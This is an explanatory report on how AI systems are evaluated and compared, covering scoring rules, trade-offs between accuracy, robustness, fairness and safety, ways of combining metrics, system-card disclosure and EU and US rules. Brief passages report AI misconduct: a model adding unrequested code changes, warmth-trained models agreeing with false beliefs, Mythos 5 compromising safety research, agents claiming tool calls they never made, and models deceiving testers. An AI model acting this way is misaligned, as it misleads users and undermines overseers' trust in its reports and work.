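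The current benchmark AA-Omniscience uses the 50% rule. Its score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. It covers 41 topics, and models must answer without searching the web. Anthropic reports a score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, about the same as for Mythos 5. The newer model declined less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. If the two models did equally well on the other questions, Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the extra ones it attempted. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, every ten of those extra answers would lower its score by 40 points. A hospital might well prefer Mythos 5 for that reason, even if a quiz player would be indifferent between the two.

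A model that answers more of the questions on which its confidence is low will get more right and more wrong. A better scoring rule removes the reward for guessing on these questions, but it doesn't add to the facts the model has learned. To give more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the model has to learn more facts or get better at detecting which of its answers are wrong.

A scoring rule can also create a conflict by design. FrontierCode, a benchmark of software tasks, fails any solution that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is helpful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 met more of the correctness criteria when it reasoned harder, but its overall score peaked at medium effort because at higher effort it started adding small improvements that nobody had requested. Telling it to be brief reduced these edits. The rule is harsh, but many programmers would agree with it,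 since someone has to review every extra change.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) further trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then compared the warm and original versions on factual questions, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

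The warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user stated.

The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities in general. The researchers also trained models in the same way to be *cold*, and these didn't show the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth caused the loss rather than the extra training.

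Still, a warm reply doesn't have to be false. A doctor can comfort a frightened patient and also say that a herbal remedy won't cure cancer. People may tend to avoid disagreement when they write kind replies, and a model could learn both habits together. If so, developers could weaken the link between warmth and agreement by adding training examples in which a warm reply corrects the user. The experiment shows the effect of one way of training for warmth, and another might reduce accuracy much less.

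The evidence from more recent models is only weak. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was less warm and less sycophantic than Mythos 5, which is consistent with the experiment. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the lower warmth may not explain the lower sycophancy.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some researchers have argued that certain conflicts between indicators follow from mathematics. The best-known case concerns adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Training a classifier on such images helps defend it, but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported that this training raised accuracy under attack from almost nothing to 45.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but lowered accuracy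 on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this loss is unavoidable. A classifier has to choose between two labels. One strong feature indicates the right label 95% of the time, and small changes to the image can't alter that feature. Many weak features, each barely better than chance, together indicate the right label over 99% of the time, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong label by shifting each one slightly.

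Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary images. The strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of these images, and the weak ones are then nearly always right. The classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, or its error rate would exceed 1%. Under attack, the strong and weak features disagree in about 95% of images, and the strong feature is then right. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the ordinary ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and its accuracy is at most about 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without an attack, but on ordinary images that is four points lower than the first classifier.

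The proof is valid, but it applies only when an attacker can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this condition on real images by measuring the distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, where each colour value was scaled to run from 0 to 1, the closest such pair was about 0.21 apart. A typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so such an attack can't move an image even halfway to one with a different label. A classifier that gave each image the label of the nearest class could in principle be perfectly accurate and robust.

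Yang and colleagues concluded that robust classifiers lose accuracy because of current training methods. The methods that made classifiers robust also made them generalise worse to new images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this problem.

Their result shows that a good classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it with the data available. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. So for these images, more data or better methods may remove the conflict. It would be unavoidable for ambiguous images, such as a blurred digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

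### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

A fairness requirement can never raise the best accuracy a court could achieve, because any rule the court could use under the requirement is also available without it. The requirement will lower that accuracy whenever the most accurate rule is unfair by the chosen definition.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data from Broward County to estimate how much fairness requirements would increase violent crime if courts detained 30% of defendants before trial. The rule that prevents the most crime detains everyone above a single risk level. Compared with this rule, equalising detention rates across racial groups raised estimated violent crime by about 9%, and equalising false positive rates raised it by about 7%. Either requirement would force the court to set different risk levels for different groups, and so release some people who are riskier than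 others it detains.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found that programmes could be made considerably fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. They studied real problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, in which an agency could help only a limited number of people. To make the programmes fairer, they adjusted the cut-off for each group so that the same share of those who needed help received it in every group.

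These findings are compatible, because the loss in performance depends on how far the cut-offs have to move. Suppose a programme has 300 places, and fairness requires replacing 20 people who each have a 48% chance of needing help with 20 who each have a 45% chance. On average, the programme would reach 0.6 fewer people in need, which lowers their share of the places by 0.2 percentage points. If the replacements each had only a 15% chance, it would reach 6.6 fewer. An agency can do this calculation with its own data before deciding whether it faces a serious trade-off.

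Both studies also measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran simulations in which they knew the true labels and could add bias to the recorded ones. When they scored predictions against the true labels, fairness and accuracy often improved together. If arrest records overstate reoffending in one group, a fairer tool could therefore look less accurate on those records while predicting actual reoffending better.

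## How can several indicators be combined into one decision?

When one system performs better and another is safer, somebody has to decide which to buy or release. Suppose a company is choosing between three systems, each scored from 0 to 1 on three indicators.

| System | Performance | Safety | Cheapness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

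The choice depends on the rule the company uses to combine the scores.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | B (0.717, against 0.667 for A and 0.650 for C) |
| Average with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | A (0.800, against 0.745 for B and 0.650 for C) |
| Share of pairwise wins | B (67%, against 50% for A and 33% for C) |
| Safety of at least 0.90, then highest performance | C |
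| Pareto frontier | A, B and C all remain |

All three are on the Pareto frontier because each is the best on one indicator. A fourth system with scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55 would be off the frontier, since B beats it on every indicator.

### Weighted averages

The ratio between two weights works as an exchange rate. With weights of 0.7 for performance and 0.2 for safety, gaining one point of performance makes up for losing 3.5 points of safety. A's lead over B on performance is worth 10.5 weighted points, while its deficits on safety and cheapness subtract only 5. Using this rule means assuming that the exchange rate is right at every level, so that a fall in safety from 0.95 to 0.85 matters as much as one from 0.35 to 0.25.

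The result also depends on the scale of each score. Suppose A costs $5 per task, B $4 and C $6. The company calculated cheapness as 1 − cost/$10. If it had divided by $100 instead, the cheapness scores would be 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94, and with equal weights C would overtake A for second place. The prices and weights would be the same, but the cheapness scores would differ so little that they would hardly affect the ranking.

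Averages are particularly uninformative when two indicators conflict. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, proved that if two scores have a correlation of ρ, no average of them with positive weights can have a correlation above

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both. One refusal benchmark described earlier had a correlation of −0.77 with a test of answering harmless requests. For that correlation the limit is 0.34, so any average of the two would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

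### Win rates and Arrow's theorem

A win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins when evaluators compare it with every other system on each indicator. In the example, each system has six comparisons, and B wins four, A three and C two. The win rate uses only the order of the systems, so changing an indicator's scale doesn't affect it. But a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5, and the result depends on which other systems are included.

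Suppose A's developer releases two more models, D (0.85, 0.50, 0.30) and E (0.80, 0.55, 0.35). Both are worse than A on every indicator, so nobody should choose them. But A beats them in all six new comparisons, while B wins only four because both models beat it on performance. A now wins 9 of its 12 comparisons and B wins 8, so A takes first place although neither A nor B has changed.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same problem in HELM's results for MMLU. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as win rates. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5. Adding models caused similar flips in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

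Evaluators can avoid this by majority vote, which ranks one system above another if it wins on more indicators. Other systems then can't affect how those two are ranked, but the votes may form a cycle. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

Arrow's theorem, from 1950, shows that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. With at least three systems and two indicators, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

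- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every indicator puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each indicator orders those two.
- No single indicator always decides the result.

Win rates violate the fourth condition, and majority votes violate the second. The theorem does not apply to weighted averages of fixed scores, because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but they need comparable scales. If evaluators rescale each score so that the best system in the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0, adding a system can again change the order of two others.

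Gordienko and colleagues argue that the first condition is unrealistic for benchmarks, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. If the systems can be arranged in a line so that each indicator's ranking falls steadily in either direction from its top system, an odd number of indicators can't produce a majority cycle. The company's three systems fit this pattern in the order A, B, C, and the majority ranking is B, A, C.

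Across many combinations of models and metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority votes were free of cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The figure was 100% for three accuracy metrics but only 80.84% for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Majority votes are therefore most dependable when the metrics measure nearly the same thing and combining them matters least. If there is a cycle and no overall winner, the researchers recommend a shortlist of the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. The user then chooses from the shortlist based on their priorities.

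### Minimum thresholds

A minimum safety threshold rules out any system that scores below it, however well the system does on other measures, and gives no credit for safety above it. A small change to the threshold can also change which system is chosen. If the company picks the best performer that meets a safety minimum, it gets A with any minimum up to 0.60, B with a minimum above 0.60 and up to 0.80, and C with a minimum above 0.80 and up to 0.95. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes such thresholds as institutional decisions rather than objective truths, and recommends studying how much the result changes when they change.

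Noise makes a fixed threshold less dependable. Suppose the safety score is the share of 100 independent tests that a system passes, and the minimum is 0.90. A system whose true rate is 0.88 will qualify about a third of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.92 will fail about 18% of the time. The chance of qualifying is higher if the developer can retest until it gets a good result.

One remedy is to allow a third verdict, "undetermined". *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, counts a target as met if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the limit, as missed if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and as undetermined otherwise. If C passed 95 of 100 tests, its 95% interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the company couldn't yet say that C meets the 0.90 minimum. If C passed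 190 of 200, the whole interval would be above 0.90. A decision that depends on several such verdicts needs intervals with a higher confidence level, because each verdict adds another chance of error.

Evaluators can also set the pass mark stricter than the level they need. Engineers call the margin between the two a guard band. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) sets the pass mark for one kind of error at 28%, half the rate that random guessing would produce (56%). With a guard band, fewer bad systems pass but more good ones fail, and someone still has to choose its width.

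### Reporting safety separately

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score so that an average couldn't hide rare disasters. They calculate it separately as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where the most severe violations count as 1 and the mildest as 0.25. An agent that causes a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score, eliminating all of these violations would raise the total by only 0.0025. The agent could gain as much from one extra point of consistency.

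The separate safety score has the same weakness because it is also an average. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, although most companies would much prefer it to the first agent. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of violations at each level of severity.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so no deterioration is acceptable. This stops a developer from trading safety for speed, but taken literally it would block an update that fixed many serious faults and introduced a trivial one. Measured safety can also fall by chance. A limit on severe violations, with an allowance for sampling error, seems more workable. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score, but they consider this a limitation and plan to look for a principled way to include it.

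### What a Pareto frontier leaves open

A Pareto frontier requires no weights or common scale, only that a higher score is better on every indicator. However, it often rules out few systems. Among ten systems whose scores are unrelated across indicators, on average about three are on the frontier with two indicators and nine with six. Sampling error can also put a system on the frontier, as with the cost-accuracy frontiers described earlier.

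The frontier can include a useful system that no weighted average would select. Suppose system A scores 0.90 and 0.50 on two indicators, B scores 0.50 and 0.90, and C scores 0.65 on both. Whatever the weights, C averages 0.65 and either A or B averages at least 0.70, so no weighted average selects C. But a company that needs at least 0.60 on both indicators can use only C.

### A current composite index

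In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights:

| Category | Evaluation | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% |
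| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

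Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index in September, saying it wanted the index to reflect real-world use and be harder to game. Evaluations with private questions or answers made up 40% of that version and make up 60% of version 5. Both aims are good reasons to prefer some tests to others, but they don't explain why each of the four categories should count for exactly a quarter.

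The index mostly measures performance. A third of the AA-Omniscience weight goes to avoiding made-up answers, and Artificial Analysis reports cost separately. Two of the tests include a veto. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks a guardrail, or for a FrontierCode task if it fails a blocking check. But these vetoes apply only within a task. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which has the highest AutomationBench score (78%), would have lost only about 4 of its 50 index points if it had broken a guardrail in every task.

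Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 57. Opus 5.5 led on three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led on the other six. It scored 4 points higher than Astra on FrontierCode and 4 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving an eighth of the total weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would cancel a one-point lead.

The choice of tests had a larger effect. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Someone who compared the two figures without noticing the new version might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen further behind.

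### How much do the weights matter?

Sha and Zhao studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. They tried 10,000 random sets of weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them, with 23 different models coming first. When the weights were close to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of cases. The model with the best overall average ranked 441st in mathematics.

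Some of the benchmarks also measured much the same thing. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, so including both gave extra weight to whatever they both measured. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did.

Other rankings are much more stable. *StoreBench* (2026) tests seven models on running an online shop and gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. Raising reliability to 0.4 and lowering business results to 0.5 swapped only the models in fifth and sixth place, whose scores were 0.014 apart. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, no model moved by more than one place when the weights of the grading criteria were changed or when the weights of a whole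 category were tripled. These rankings are probably more stable because they contain fewer models with nearly equal scores.

Evaluators can report the range of weights over which a choice holds. If the company in the example splits the weight not given to performance equally between safety and cheapness, A wins when performance gets more than half of the total, and B wins otherwise. The managers then only have to agree on whether performance matters more than safety and cheapness combined.

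### Matching the rule to the decision

A buyer can often replace weights with money. Suppose each successful task is worth $20, and the costs per task are the $5, $4 and $6 above. Before counting harm, A is worth $13 per task, B $11 and C $6. Suppose 5% of tasks are risky and the safety score is the share of these that a system handles safely. A then causes harm in 2% of all tasks, B in 1% and C in 0.25%. A is the best choice if each harmful incident costs less than $200, B if it costs between $200 and about $667, and C if it costs between about $667 and $2,400. Above that, the buyer should use none of them. This method works less well if the harm falls on other people or nobody can put a price on it. In those cases, the buyer should set a minimum safety score first.

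Buyers who rely on a published index need one with weights that suit their work. Artificial Analysis has separate indexes for several professions and weights each capability by how often it comes up in the job. Tool use counts for 35% in business operations and 5% in law. Weighting by frequency is sensible for predicting how much useful work a model will do, but it can undervalue rare, serious errors. A made-up drug dose could kill a patient, yet avoiding made-up answers counts for only 10% in the medical index, compared with 15% in the legal one.

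A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider harm to people who never chose to use it, which favours minimum thresholds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If L is 100 and the developer initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the paper calculates that the developer needs at least 915 tests with no harmful result if an unsafe model would cause harm in 1% of tests, and 92,097 if the rate is 0.01%. Tests alone are therefore unlikely to justify a release when the harms are very rare.

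Whether a result should veto a release also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) distinguishes failures that anyone can verify in an agent's log, such as claiming to have used a tool without calling it, from scores that depend on a model judge's assessment. Bousetouane is affiliated with a company that develops agent-testing software, but the distinction is sound. A single verified failure can be enough to stop a release, while a slightly low judge score is better treated as a reason to run more tests.

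Regulators need a rule that applies to every company in the same way, so they can't leave the weights to each developer. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that somebody therefore has to choose a threshold. Whoever chooses it might compare the system with an average person or with the best one, and may need separate thresholds for different metrics. They also have to decide how much of the uncertainty range must be above the threshold. A rule that requires the lower end of a 95% interval to exceed 0.90 is much stricter for a company that runs 100 tests than for one that runs 10,000, so it gives companies a reason to test more.

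Researchers usually don't have to pick a winner, so they can publish every score along with the frontier. A single index can still be useful for tracking progress. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. That is reasonable for estimating general ability, but a benchmark that separates models well may be irrelevant to a particular buyer. If researchers also publish the individual scores, the buyer can reweight them without rerunning the tests.

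## Which indicators do developers report and laws require?

Buyers and regulators can only weigh indicators for which someone has published results. For a new model, many of those results come from the developer's own system card, so developers' choices about what to report largely determine which comparisons others can make.

### One system card, sorted by indicator

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, has seven chapters of results that fill 134 pages. The table sorts those pages under the six indicators.

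| Indicator | What the card covers | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Performance | Coding, search, office work, health, life sciences, languages | 30 | 22% |
| Fairness | Political even-handedness, BBQ | 4 | 3% |
| Safety | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful requests, misuse of agents | 42 | 31% |
| Robustness and reliability | Prompt injection | 10 | 7% |
| Behavioural features | Alignment audit, honesty, character, model welfare | 48 | 36% |
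| Cost | No chapter | 0 | 0% |

Page counts are a crude measure, and some pages could go under another indicator. For example, about four pages of performance tests in different languages could also count as fairness. Still, the balance of indicators is very different from that in the research papers described earlier, most of which were performance benchmarks.

The card's ten pages on robustness all concern deliberate attacks. No heading covers whether the model gives the same result twice or copes with a reworded request. The card also has no chapter on cost, although Anthropic advertises "near-Opus intelligence at Sonnet pricing" in the introduction. The closest it comes to covering ethical cost is a short passage on data workers, where Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay but gives no pay rates.

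Page count also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Because Sonnet 5 wasn't its most capable model, the company used only automated tests for biological weapons, without expert red-teaming or uplift trials, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, which also disclosed less than Anthropic about contamination and about how their models compared with competitors'.

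They also criticised how Anthropic presented bad news. The card included the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research, but put it under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers who read only a card's summary may therefore miss some of its most important results.

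### What other developers leave out

The most detailed survey of these gaps is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties, and scored how much detail each gave on seven social impacts. A report got 0 if it didn't mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. For environmental and financial costs, they also gave credit for information about hardware and resources.

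The table shows average scores for six developers. Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are known for models with downloadable weights.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Performance gaps between groups | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
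| Privacy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Environmental cost | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Financial cost | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Anthropic and Mistral reported nothing on environmental cost, and OpenAI reported very little. Meta reported environmental cost in detail, and DeepSeek gave more information on financial cost than the other five developers. But releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a fuller report, as Mistral's scores show. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content.

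Across the whole study, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in diligence, because the researchers found third-party studies by searching for each subject. Those studies were bound to have something to report on it, whereas a developer's report could be about something else. The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives, not the quality of its tests. The sample ends in the third quarter of 2025, so it excludes the latest cards.

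Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a comparison of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all the developers published results on the standard capability benchmarks. But on nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and related properties, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two.

A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model. Developers also run internal safety tests, but they rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks. Some may have good reasons to skip a particular benchmark. HarmBench, for example, is one of the nine but no longer distinguishes between the best models. When developers use different tests, buyers can't compare the results. A buyer could read 42 pages on the safety of Sonnet 5 and still not know whether it is safer than a competitor's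 model.

The AI Index also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

Even when developers report a fairness result, it may be of little use. Desai and colleagues observe that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias test in recent commercial releases, although it correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The fairness reporting in Sonnet 5's card is more useful because it also includes BBQ's separate bias score and a test of political even-handedness.

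### Why the gaps exist

Developers may leave an indicator out because reporting it doesn't help them sell the model, because testing is expensive or because nobody agrees on a good test. Reuel and colleagues heard all three explanations when they interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

The evidence that commercial incentives affect what developers report is strongest for environmental impact. The average score on this subject fell from 2.25 among the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 among the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Different companies release models in different quarters, but scores also fell within individual companies. Developers had reported these figures before, so a lack of methods can't explain why they stopped. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad.

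The evidence of a decline is weaker for bias. Meta reported detailed results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. A company interviewee said developers were playing down bias because of the political climate. But the average bias score in the last quarter of the sample was 1.09, its highest since early 2023.

Incentives would also explain why developers cover sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than any other subject. Interviewees said companies worry that a toxic answer could damage their reputation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, in which Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre review about 110 studies, similarly concludes that, because of commercial competition, record scores often take priority over broader social concerns.

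Expense is a less convincing explanation for the largest companies. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one version of ARC-AGI. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, academic developers averaged 0.77 and companies 0.56, although universities usually have much less money. But expense may well matter for small organisations, and an interviewee from a non-profit said it lacked the staff for such evaluations. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 48% of businesses named budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI and 59% named gaps in knowledge. Many of those businesses presumably use AI rather than develop it, so the survey is only indirect evidence about system cards.

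The lack of agreed tests is a real problem for fairness. A metric that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for medical diagnosis, and the developer of a general model doesn't know which of these its customers will build. Reuel and colleagues also blame missing methods for the lack of reporting on data workers. That seems less persuasive, because a company doesn't need a new benchmark to publish what it pays its data workers.

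Ten interviews are a small sample, and few of the participants came from small organisations or from outside Europe and North America. But one company's representative said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which suggests that commercial incentives or regulation might change developers' behaviour.

### What the EU AI Act requires

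The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots.

Article 15 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the system's level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks.

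The Act's terms don't quite match the six indicators. It defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is broader than accuracy, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machine-learning researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem, but Article 15 puts them under cybersecurity. That article mentions bias only for systems that keep learning and might be influenced by their own biased outputs. Article 10 deals with bias more directly by requiring developers to examine their data for it.

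Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify a metric. The choice of metric can make a useless system look good. If only 5% of applicants were suitable for a job, a screening tool that rejected everyone would be 95% accurate. Buyers would need to know how many suitable applicants the tool missed.

Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Partly because of the delay, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring,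 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Since 2 August 2025, the law has required all developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They don't have to publish that figure, so they can leave it out of the system card.

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have further duties. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should evaluate the model, particularly before its first release, and that the testers can be internal or independent. Enforcement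 began on 2 August 2026.

Systemic risks include serious effects on health, public security and fundamental rights. Discrimination on a large enough scale could count as a systemic risk, but Article 55 doesn't require a fairness test or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so developers mostly rely on a code of practice.

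### The code of practice and US guidance

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI* on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, but developers that don't follow it must show in some other adequate way that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter is more specific than the Act about how to test. Developers should use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

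Weak prompting can make a capable model look incapable, so the code also requires developers to try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must also guard against the model deceiving its testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises these duties and stresses that the tests should match what a misuser could realistically do. A low score from a simple chat prompt wouldn't be enough if an attacker could give the model tools.

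Independent evaluators must normally assess the model too, with access to versions that have the fewest safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can skip this assessment only if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, since the developer decides how hard to look and what terms to offer.

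The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It covers more of the indicators, including fairness and environmental impact, than either of the EU articles, but lets organisations decide how much risk to accept. In the business survey that Stanford HAI cites, 33% of organisations said the framework influenced their responsible AI practices.

The table compares the three texts.

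| Indicator | EU Article 15, high-risk systems | EU Article 55, most capable models | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared to users | Only where it creates systemic risk | Validity |
| Fairness | Biased feedback loops | Only as part of systemic risk | Harmful bias |
| Safety | Not a separate heading | Systemic risks | Safety |
| Robustness and reliability | Errors, faults and attacks | Adversarial testing, cybersecurity | Reliability, security, resilience |
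| Behavioural features | Consistent performance only | Only where they create systemic risk | Not a separate heading |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Environmental impact |
| Minimum score | None | None | None |

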